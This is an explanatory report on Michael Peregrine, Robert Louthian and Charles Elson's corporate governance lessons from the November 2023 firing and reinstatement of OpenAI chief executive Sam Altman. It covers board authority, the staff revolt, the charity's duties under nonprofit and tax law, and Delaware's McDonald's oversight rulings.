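# Michael W. Peregrine on the OpenAI Board Crisis of November 2023

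## Who Peregrine is and what happened at OpenAI

Michael W. Peregrine is an American lawyer who advises boards of directors and writes about them for Forbes. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days agreed to take him back. In January 2024, Peregrine and two co-authors published a set of lessons from the crisis. Their central claim is that the law makes the board, not the chief executive, responsible for the conduct of a company's business. They add that a board that reverses a decision mainly under outside pressure will almost always lose credibility.

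Their short essay, *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024), appeared on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog on 26 January. They assume readers know the events, and Altman is the only person at OpenAI they name. They wrote it before the law firm WilmerHale finished reviewing the firing, and they relied largely on OpenAI's web pages and press reports for the facts.

### Peregrine and his writing on AI

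Peregrine was for many years a partner in Chicago at the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, now McDermott Will & Schulte. He has since become a Fellow at the consulting firm SullivanCotter, where he advises the corporate governance practice, according to the firm's profile of him. His clients at McDermott included hospital systems, universities, disease charities and insurers, and his biography there highlights his work with boards facing internal conflict, confidential investigations or bad press. He also wrote a monograph on conflicts of interest in nonprofit boards. In 2024 he became a Fellow of the American College of Governance Counsel, an invitation-only honorary society for governance lawyers in the United States and Canada. Hospital systems are often charities that own businesses, so OpenAI's arrangement probably looked less strange to him than to most technology investors.

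Robert C. Louthian III is a McDermott lawyer in Washington who advises tax-exempt organisations. He spent seven years as an attorney in the tax authority's exempt organisations division, according to the firm's page on him. Charles Elson is the founding director of the University of Delaware's Weinberg Center for Corporate Governance and holds an emeritus chair at the university, according to The Conference Board.

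McDermott's website lists at least four of Peregrine's Forbes columns on AI, with a one-line description of each. *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Sends A Message To Corporate Leaders On AI Risk* is about how government regulation affects directors, and *War, Pestilence, Extinction And Artificial Intelligence* is about the technology's potential risks. *The Looming Board Challenge* is about AI becoming part of every company's strategy. A fourth column is about how corporate leaders can monitor AI in their own organisations. None of the descriptions mentions Altman's firing.

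Peregrine returned to the subject in October 2024, in a guest article for The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability. He welcomed a report on technology in the boardroom from the National Association of Corporate Directors because he thought the debate about AI had not fully considered what boards themselves should do. He distinguished board oversight from what companies usually call "AI governance", a management framework of internal policies and standards for developing and using AI, and warned against treating the framework as a substitute for oversight. He expected resistance from researchers and developers who think directors will needlessly slow innovation, and wrote that boards should listen to them while setting up formal oversight. He does not discuss OpenAI in the article, but he and his co-authors had already applied the same division of labour between board and management to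 the company.

This report takes Peregrine's views on the crisis only from the full text of the January 2024 essay. It does not draw on the Forbes columns, including one of 9 January 2024 that the authors cite in their note on reversing decisions. Three people signed the essay and nothing in it shows who wrote which lesson, so its views belong to all three.

### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a single 501(c)(3) organisation, a US tax-exempt body that must operate exclusively for charitable or similar purposes. Its stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in all areas, benefits all of humanity. Directors of any company owe it a fiduciary duty, which legally requires them to act with care and loyalty. Directors of a charity also owe that duty to its purpose.

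Research on this scale needed more money than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit subsidiary, a business that could take investors' money but limited their returns. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* describes a partnership, OpenAI LP, governed by the nonprofit's board and reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion. Outside investors and employees who bought into the partnership accepted the cap and signed an agreement that put the business under the nonprofit's board and bound it to the nonprofit's charitable purposes. The partnership held the majority of another company, OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft was a minority owner.

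Microsoft had pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors, but OpenAI's investors could not, as Confino (2023) explained during the crisis in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of the board add or remove members, and The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* (2023) described the board as answerable only to itself.

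Legal control was one thing and practical leverage another. Confino pointed out that investors might withhold future funding, depending on the terms of their deals, and that Microsoft supplied the computing power on which OpenAI's technology ran. The company also depended on a few hundred specialists whom any competitor would have been glad to hire. (OpenAI replaced the capped-profit arrangement in October 2025. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the original nonprofit, under the name OpenAI Foundation, still controls it, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.)

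### The crisis day by day

In mid-November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, whom OpenAI called independent directors, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. An independent director usually has no job at the organisation and no material financial interest in it, and OpenAI specified that its independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.

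A majority of four out of six votes was enough to dismiss the chief executive, as the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* (2023) noted. Sutskever and the three outside directors cast those votes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later summary of the affair, dates the vote to Thursday 16 November. Brockman, who as chairman would normally have called the meeting, did not know about it.

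The board announced its decision on Friday 17 November in *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023). It said that after a "deliberative review process" it had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to exercise its responsibilities, and that it no longer had confidence in him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his board seat and his position as chair but was supposed to stay on as an employee; he resigned the same day. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly learned of the decision one minute before the public did.

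Throughout the crisis, the directors refused to give examples of what Altman had concealed or misstated, so staff and investors had only the announcement to judge by. Some of the detail came out under oath in May 2026, at the trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. KTVU reported that the court dismissed Musk's claims. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Her starting point was that Sutskever had approached her with his own worries. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying" and accusing Altman of setting executives against one another. Altman told the court that he considered himself honest and trustworthy.

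Over the weekend of 18 and 19 November, the directors negotiated about whether and how Altman and Brockman might return. Murati, whom they had just promoted, pressed to rehire both men in different roles, though she had earlier expressed doubts about Altman to board members. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, she and other executives told the directors at one meeting that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes.

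Altman appeared at OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday, but that night the board declined to reinstate him. It replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and that other OpenAI staff could join them.

That offer gave the employees an alternative, and on Monday 20 November they sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI," they wrote, as quoted in the Sun Journal (2023). Around 500 people had signed at the outset and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the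 day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, or 97 per cent, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. Other reports put the total workforce between about 750 and 778, which barely changes the proportion.

Sutskever was among the signatories. He had voted for the firing four days earlier and had since publicly apologised for it. At the 2026 trial, he said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still holding out. Venture capital investors were looking into legal action against them, and rival companies were courting OpenAI's researchers and customers. Even so, a person close to the talks told the Financial Times that the board was ready to test whether the staff would really walk out.

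Late on Tuesday 21 November, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under what it called a new initial board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair it, and the other members would be the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Gordon (2023) noted in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* that D'Angelo was the only director to remain from the old board. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* that Nadella, who had complained on Monday that "surprises are bad", called the change a first essential step towards more stable governance.

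OpenAI made the formal announcement on 29 November in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* (2023), which contained messages from Altman and Taylor. Altman returned as chief executive but did not regain his board seat. Murati became chief technology officer again, and Brockman returned. Sutskever left the board while he and the company discussed what he would do next. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer at board meetings. Taylor promised to recruit more directors and to have a board committee oversee an independent review of the events. He and Summers chose WilmerHale in December to conduct the review. Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost any employees or customers.

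### The eight lessons

Peregrine, Louthian and Elson draw eight lessons from the affair. Their lesson on risk relies on the oversight duty, the duty of directors under Delaware law to set up reporting on serious risks and to respond to warning signs. In the authors' order, the lessons are:

1. The board is legally responsible for the business, and the chief executive acts as its delegate.
2. The board has a fiduciary duty to monitor the chief executive, however valuable that person is.
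3. Boards should have the courage to reverse mistaken decisions, but should not do so mainly under outside pressure.
4. Directors should oversee AI risks and receive safety reports from management.
5. A staff revolt that appears to succeed may encourage employees elsewhere to defy their boards.
6. Altruistic ideals and capped profits do not in themselves amount to operating exclusively for charity.
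7. Directors of a nonprofit owe a duty to its mission, even when the mission is vague.
8. Founders should understand a legal structure and its consequences before they adopt it.

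## The board's power to fire the chief executive and to reverse itself

### The chief executive as delegate

Peregrine, Louthian and Elson begin their lessons on the CLS Blue Sky Blog by saying that corporate law generally does not recognise "the unitary executive theory", a phrase from American constitutional argument. They use it to mean an all-powerful chief executive whom the board advises but does not supervise. The law makes the board responsible for the conduct of the business, and the chief executive acts as the board's delegate, with authority that the directors can take back.

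Because directors remain responsible for work they delegate, the authors treat monitoring the chief executive as a fiduciary duty, however valuable that person is. They do not explain why candour matters so much here, but outside directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive. If they cannot rely on what they hear, they cannot supervise, even when the company is thriving. The authors conclude that material concerns about candour "could constitute grounds for termination". They ask for concerns, not proof, and do not claim that a board must act on them.

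At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, witnesses on opposite sides agreed that a board may have grounds to fire its chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the organisation but does not manage it, that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of its job, and that it may fire one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. But Nadella, who had backed Altman throughout, agreed that a lack of candour would be grounds to fire a chief executive, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*.

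### What the former directors allege

It is harder to say whether OpenAI's directors had good grounds for firing Altman. Toner gave her first long account in a May 2024 podcast interview, which Hetzner (2024) covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She accused Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". Her best-known example is that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She said that Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for each episode, but that all four directors who voted to fire him eventually concluded they could not believe him.

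In October 2023, weeks before the firing, Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. She also alleges that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. In an October 2025 deposition, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article, and that at one point he supported removing her. Altman was not alone in objecting to the paper, but that doesn't show whether he lied about it.

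McCauley's sworn account resembles Toner's. In video testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice, she spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and of repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and spent about that long gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The outside directors asked him to put the evidence in writing, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions.

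Much of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever testified in the deposition that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought of an internal safety review for a model called GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not asked Kwon. He admitted under questioning that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". At trial, Musk's lawyer put a version of the same allegation to Schizer, who replied that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming the facts put to him, as expert witnesses do, so his answer is not evidence for them.

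Murati testified that she stood by her criticisms of Altman but called them "completely management related", as Field reported in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Altman denies having been dishonest. The trial did not settle the matter because Musk was suing for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, not over the firing.

### What WilmerHale found

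WilmerHale's lawyers examined the firing, conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, but not the report. According to the summary, the firm found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and that the board's announcement had accurately described its decision and reasons. Those reasons did not include concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners. Taylor told reporters that the firm had also concluded that the old board acted in good faith (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024).

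WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, took the second conclusion to mean that the board should not have fired him. That reading overstates the finding, because a board may be free to dismiss someone without being obliged to. Six weeks earlier, Peregrine and his co-authors had claimed only that doubts about candour could justify dismissal, and the review supports them on that point. Whether wiser directors would have used their discretion differently remains open.

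The firm was more critical of the process, finding that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. These criticisms bear directly on the essay's third lesson, which begins with the quality of board decisions and singles out the hiring and firing of chief executives. Delaware's duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts before they decide, as lawyers at Foley & Lardner explained in their analysis of the affair. Nobody has established that OpenAI's directors breached that duty, but a memo full of unchecked reports and the lack of a hearing for Altman would have made them harder to defend.

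Sutskever, who voted for the firing, now shares some of this criticism. At trial he called the process rushed, blamed the directors' inexperience and said that they had received "legal advice that wasn't very good", as WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* also reported. The lawyers at Foley & Lardner had doubted that the board seriously consulted anyone before it acted, but his testimony shows that it had some legal advice. In the reported testimony, Sutskever did not identify the board's lawyers or describe what they had recommended, so outsiders cannot check his complaint. Experts who spoke to Atkins (2026) for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* thought poor governance was a more likely explanation than bad legal advice. That also fits the essay better, since a board that is responsible for the business is also responsible for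 how it uses its lawyers.

There are reasons to be careful with the review. Taylor and Summers, who ran the committee that hired WilmerHale, had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back. According to WIRED, Nadella acknowledged at trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, although he described Microsoft's input as suggestions. One person whom WilmerHale interviewed told The Washington Post that the firm had offered no way to share information confidentially. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter TheZvi, took this as a sign that the investigation "probably was not real". That seems too strong, because a firm bent on clearing Altman would have had little reason to confirm that the board really fired him for the reason it gave. But OpenAI's summary does not include a finding on whether the board's accusation was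 true.

### The test for reversing a decision

In their third lesson, Peregrine, Louthian and Elson also write that boards should have the courage to reverse decisions that they believe rested on mistaken impressions, inaccurate data or exculpatory information. (They presumably mean exculpatory information that comes to light later, since it would not be a reason to fire someone.) A board that reverses a decision "primarily on the basis of external pressure" will almost always lose its credibility, they write. They do not apply this test to Altman's return. Doing so would mean asking what the directors learned between 16 and 21 November, and what other people were threatening to do.

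The directors seem to have learned nothing new about Altman's candour before they reversed themselves. On Sunday 19 November they said in a statement, quoted by Field, that they stood firmly by their decision and that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. That night Murati texted Altman that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons" he could not be chief executive. Sutskever changed sides the next day, but the reason he gave was the company's survival, as Calcalist reported, not new trust in Altman. WilmerHale's findings cannot have influenced the reversal, because the committee did not hire the firm until 8 December. It then used the firm's work to endorse a decision the board had already made.

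The board faced pressure from others besides the employees who signed the letter. In an interview covered by Robison (2023) in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, Toner said a company lawyer had told her that the firing might bring about OpenAI's collapse and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign at once. She called this an intimidation tactic. McCauley testified that Nadella had appeared interested in restoring the old leadership, and Nadella denied demanding it, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. Sutskever told the court that the outside directors looked for another solution and discussed merging with Anthropic.

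As far as candour is concerned, the reinstatement looks like the kind of reversal the authors warn against. But the directors had also misjudged the consequences of the firing. WilmerHale found that they expected it to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. By Monday they had good evidence that they were mistaken, because nearly all the employees were threatening to leave and the company's largest investor had offered them somewhere to go. The board had learned something about whether the company could survive without its chief executive, but nothing about his honesty. Both the company's survival and his honesty matter in deciding whether to keep him.

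The letter was uncertain evidence of how many employees would leave, because signing a letter is easier than resigning and the directors gave in before they found out. The firing had also derailed a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let employees sell their shares. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner therefore found it understandable that staff opposed any disruption, and some of the signatures may have had more to do with the sale than with Altman's leadership. Microsoft had its own reasons for making an offer. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

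Counting threats as evidence also creates a problem for the test. Any group strong enough to wreck a company could then supply its board with a respectable reason to give way. A partial answer is to ask whether the directors could have known about the danger beforehand, and at OpenAI they largely could. Mowshowitz listed several warning signs on TheZvi, among them that the company was little without its people and Microsoft, that Altman had no equity to lose if it collapsed, and that the board lacked the employees' trust. All of this was true before the vote. The worse failure was therefore in the first decision, and once the directors had made it, neither course left to them was good. (Toner's reply, that even OpenAI's destruction might be consistent with its mission, depends on what a charity's directors owe to its purpose.)

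The prediction about credibility is hard to test for a similar reason, because the directors had lost their standing with the people who mattered most before they changed their minds. On Monday, while the board was still refusing to reverse itself, the employees had already declared it incapable of overseeing OpenAI. Nadella called the affair "amateur city" in court, but he was complaining about the firing and the lack of a specific explanation for it.

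### A union without a union

Peregrine, Louthian and Elson discuss the workforce separately, in their fifth lesson. They worry that if people believe the employee revolt influenced the decision to bring Altman back, employees elsewhere may feel emboldened to defy their own boards. They do not assert that the employees forced his return. They say the revolt suggests "informal unionization without the actual union".

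The comparison works up to a point. OpenAI's staff did not stop work, but they made a joint demand backed by a joint threat, which no individual could have done alone. Unions, however, usually bargain with management over pay and conditions, while OpenAI's employees wanted to choose who governed the company, and management was on their side. Murati was the first to sign the letter. In text messages that became trial exhibits, Altman asked her whether it was time to send it to the board, according to Field. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to tell them of "an evil coup", which is hearsay but also suggests that management supported the revolt. On this evidence the revolt was partly a contest between the board and the chief executive to whom it had delegated authority. The first lesson describes who holds authority in such a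 contest but not who is likely to win it. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner advise their clients not to confuse legal control with actual power, and OpenAI's directors had much more legal control than actual power.

The management adviser Ram Charan blamed the board for the revolt. In *The Real Lessons of OpenAI Are About Talent*, he could not recall another case of employees with rare expertise claiming power over the board of a multi-billion-dollar organisation and winning. OpenAI had no factories or shops, only people who could leave and start a competitor, and he thought the directors had failed to show imagination and humility. He advises settling disputes with key people before they escalate, and not surprising or humiliating anyone in public. He regards non-compete agreements as a band-aid. He expects similar revolts at other companies as specialists produce a growing share of their value.

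Both forecasts rest on a single case. OpenAI's employees had scarce skills, a large share sale pending and, within three days of the firing, an outside employer ready to hire all of them. Few workforces have any of these advantages, let alone all three. Charan's account is nevertheless more useful to a director, because he gives the board something to do before the letter arrives. The essay contains a warning about the example a board may set by giving way, but no advice on how to avoid having to.

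### The missing successor

In *OpenAI storm*, a column for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Ram Mohan argues that boards usually shrink from challenging "star" chief executives, although the record suggests that they should not. Some stars produced exceptional returns by taking excessive risks, as at Royal Bank of Scotland and Lehman Brothers, and others through outright fraud, as at the blood-testing company Theranos. He credits the four OpenAI directors with uncommon courage but thinks they were wrong to act without consulting Microsoft and without a successor in place. If a board believes that no one can replace its chief executive, that belief is likely to prove correct.

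His remedy makes the essay's second lesson practical, since a board's duty to monitor a very valuable chief executive means little if it has no one else to appoint. The trial evidence supports him. The directors named Murati interim chief executive, but Toner testified, as Field reported, that Murati did not want to serve unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner faulted her for not seeing that her own support would have done the most to make it legitimate. That is a fair complaint about Murati, but the directors could have secured her public backing before they announced anything.

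Telling more people, at Microsoft or inside OpenAI, would have made a leak more likely. Sutskever had kept his memo from Altman because he thought Altman would stifle the discussions. Ram Mohan does not address the risk of a leak. Succession planning reduces it, because a board can routinely prepare a replacement long before it considers firing anyone.

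## Charitable purpose, corporate structure and AI risk

### Whom the directors serve

Whether a charity's directors may let its business collapse depends on whom or what they serve. Directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties of care and loyalty to its charitable purposes, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. In their seventh lesson on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Peregrine, Louthian and Elson write that this duty holds even when the purpose is "seemingly amorphous". They call for particular discipline from directors whose charity controls a business that outweighs it economically.

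OpenAI's directors faced both difficulties. The board of a cancer charity can ask whether a grant is likely to help cancer patients. OpenAI's directors could argue that releasing a powerful model early would benefit humanity by giving people a useful tool sooner, or that delaying it would benefit humanity because the model might be dangerous. Both arguments could be sincere, and the board could not ask humanity as a whole which it preferred. But investors and employees know roughly what a delay would cost them.

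The difference in size made this worse. In a January 2024 letter to California's attorney general, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) put the nonprofit's reported assets at about $18.5 million, against a valuation of $86 billion for the business. The smaller figure understates the nonprofit's wealth because it leaves out its control of the business and its claim on profits above the investors' caps, rights that Public Citizen thought were worth far more. Still, almost everything that staff, suppliers and investors cared about was in the subsidiary.

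Peregrine and his co-authors leave open whether destroying the company could have been consistent with the board's mission, and call for more discussion of the question. OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles, partly answers it. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Critics of the company point to this commitment in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Directors who may have to stop competing can hardly have a duty to preserve the business at any cost.

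But the duty also requires directors to consider the consequences. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, which has no charitable purpose, they would have kept building the technology and the nonprofit would have lost its influence over them. Toner was right that the mission could in principle justify destroying the company, but it is hard to see how it would have justified doing so in those circumstances.

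### Showing that a business serves a charity

In the sixth lesson, which is about tax, the authors warn that "effective altruism" and a "capped profit model" do not necessarily show that a 501(c)(3) organisation is operating exclusively for charity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Believing in it may explain why people founded an organisation, but it doesn't show what the organisation has done since. Similarly, a profit cap limits how much investors can take from a business, but doesn't restrict what the business does to earn it. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out $1 billion before the nonprofit received any excess.

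The authors add that a charity may own a company purely as an investment, but that this is harder when the company's work was once the charity's only activity. A university that owns shares still teaches students, whereas OpenAI had moved its research staff into the subsidiary, leaving the nonprofit with little charitable work except governing the business. The authors therefore want the board's decisions about a subsidiary to "thoughtfully and formally reflect" how those decisions support the charity's purposes, not just the likely financial return.

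They cite no case or tax ruling for this, and the law may require less. Benjamin Leff, a scholar of nonprofit law, explained the rules in an article for ProMarket about Musk's lawsuit. Private inurement occurs when insiders, such as a chief executive, use their influence over a charity to enrich themselves, and the tax authority can punish it severely. Private benefit is an excessive gain for outsiders, such as Microsoft, and the only penalty is the loss of tax-exempt status. The authority judges joint ventures between charities and businesses by a control test it developed for hospital mergers in the 1990s. It presumes that a venture serves charitable purposes if the charity has enough control over it.

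On Leff's account, independent directors who control the business have already done most of what the tax law requires. A written record is useful evidence that they really have that control, which became much easier to doubt after the board reversed itself.

The employee share sale that OpenAI was planning in November 2023 would make a good example, though the authors don't work through one. The directors of an ordinary company might record in the minutes that the price was attractive and that staff wanted the money. A charity's directors would have to start from its purpose. They might explain that OpenAI needs scarce specialists to develop AI safely, that competitors are offering these specialists cash, and that a sale would let them collect some of their pay without leaving. The directors would also explain why they preferred a sale to higher salaries.

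The record would next deal with private gain. It would name any directors or officers with shares to sell, confirm that they did not vote, and include independent evidence that they were getting no better price than anyone else. It would also confirm that the buyer accepted the profit cap and the priority of the mission. The possible harm to that mission would be the hardest part to address, because staff who expect a large payout have a reason to oppose anything that threatens the valuation, including a delay to an unsafe model. The directors would have to explain why they accepted this risk or how they would reduce it, perhaps through smaller and more regular sales. Lawyers can write such a record to justify a decision already made, but having to address the risk to the mission would at least make the board discuss it.

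(OpenAI completed a sale in February 2024, at a valuation of $80 billion, according to *Amoral Drift*. The valuation a year earlier had been $29 billion.)

### Knowing the structure

Peregrine's eighth lesson is to understand a structure before adopting it, because he infers from the crisis that several groups connected with OpenAI "did not fully appreciate" its nonprofit form or the board's authority. The advice is sensible, but OpenAI had given investors ample notice, both in the agreements they signed and on its website, which advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The investors probably knew what the documents said but did not expect the directors to act on them.

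The lesson applies better to Musk. Leff understood the lawsuit to mean that Musk considered open-source products essential to OpenAI's mission, and replied that, if so, the founding documents should have said this clearly. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation commits the company only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which leaves the decision to the directors.

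### The McDonald's rulings

Even a disciplined board cannot serve a mission if nobody tells it about the dangers, so the fourth lesson calls for a "McDonald's-grounded internal AI safety reporting mechanism" from the executive team. "McDonald's" refers to two 2023 rulings by the Delaware Court of Chancery, the business court of the state where OpenAI is incorporated. McDonald's shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, alleging that its directors and its head of human resources, David Fairhurst, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment.

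Directors already owed the oversight duty, and breached it only if they knowingly neglected reporting or consciously ignored red flags. In January 2023, Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster ruled in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers, the company's senior executives, owe the same duty. Directors depend on full-time managers for information, so those managers must make a good-faith effort to gather it and pass it upwards. The duty normally covers only an officer's own area, although an especially egregious red flag may extend it further, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*. Officers are liable only if they acted in bad faith.

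The second ruling, Laster's *Opinion Dismissing Claims Against Director Defendants* (2023), shows how much protection that gives. On 1 March, he accepted that the complaint showed the directors knew of coordinated complaints to the federal employment regulator, a strike in ten cities, a senator's inquiry and harassment by Fairhurst himself. But they had then hired consultants, revised policies and introduced training, so he could not infer bad faith. He noted that even a grossly negligent response would not have been enough for liability.

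The claim against Fairhurst failed too. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*, Laster noted that the shareholders had not first asked the board to sue. The court dismissed the suit because they had not shown that asking would be futile, as Simpson Thacher's memo *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) explains. The officers' duty therefore comes from a case in which no officer or director had to pay anything.

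### A safety warning on its way up

Suppose a tester at an AI company finds, a week before a launch, that the new model sometimes gives usable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The tester reports this through a system that the head of safety, a senior officer, is responsible for. The head of safety confirms the result and orders a fix. Because directors would want to know about a problem this serious, the head of safety reports it to the chief executive and the board's safety committee. The committee asks how often the failure occurs, postpones the launch until testers have checked the fix, and records its reasons.

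An officer who deliberately concealed the result could be liable, while directors who had no reason to suspect this could say they had relied on the officer in good faith. Directors who received the warning and consciously ignored it could also be liable. Directors who responded by ordering a fix would almost certainly not be liable, even if the fix later failed.

The McDonald's case also shows how such a reporting line can fail. The audit committee heard about Fairhurst's conduct from the chief executive, Stephen Easterbrook, who was a close friend of Fairhurst's, according to the complaint. Easterbrook recommended halving Fairhurst's target bonus for the year instead of applying the company's zero-tolerance policy, and the committee agreed. The reporting line that Peregrine and his co-authors propose has the same weakness because it runs through the executive team. This weakness would be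 most dangerous at a company whose directors had stopped believing the chief executive, as OpenAI's said they had. A head of safety who could go directly to an independent director would be better placed to warn the board.

The authors also mention allegations that the board was deeply concerned about the safety of Altman's development strategy, which would have related to one of OpenAI's core missions. They were right to call these allegations, because OpenAI's later summary of the WilmerHale review did not support safety concerns as the cause of the firing. Boards still need safety reports, but the crisis is better evidence of what happens when directors distrust their main source of information than when they ignore a safety warning.

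### A duty without shareholders

The oversight cases concern harm to the corporation, such as lawsuits, lost trust and damage to its reputation. A dangerous AI model might be legal and profitable, at least for a while, so shareholders might have nothing to complain about. A reckless release would, however, directly harm the purpose of a charity that exists to make AI safe. The charity's directors also owe a duty of loyalty, which they breach if they fail at oversight in bad faith. The oversight doctrine therefore ought to apply to charities too, and may even fit them better. But Peregrine and his co-authors cite no case that applies it to a charity, and they write only of the law's "likely expectations".

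Enforcement is a bigger problem. According to *Amoral Drift*, usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of duty at a nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". Evelyn Brody observed in the Indiana Law Journal that few attorneys general have the money or the inclination for aggressive enforcement against charities.

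Musk got some claims before a jury but lost because they came too late, according to Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?*. Shareholders of ordinary companies can sue more easily, though they seldom win. In August 2026, *Duty of Oversight*, an article on TheCorporateCounsel.net, reported that the Delaware court had confirmed the high standard for oversight claims in a new suit over safety at Boeing. An earlier Boeing suit had met that standard and settled for a very large sum in 2021.

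### Whether any structure can hold

All these duties fall on directors and officers. The engineers who can resign and the supplier that can switch off the computers have no comparable duty to the charity's purpose. *Amoral Drift* takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used the phrase for the tendency of public companies to shed social commitments under pressure from the stock market. The chapter argues that OpenAI protected its board from shareholders but then gave a share of future profits to parties with far more leverage, namely Microsoft and employees with scarce skills, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

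The chapter presents this account of the crisis as partly speculative. But the employees had the same leverage whatever their motives were. That is a problem for the seventh lesson, because disciplined directors may make better decisions and still be no more able to enforce them.

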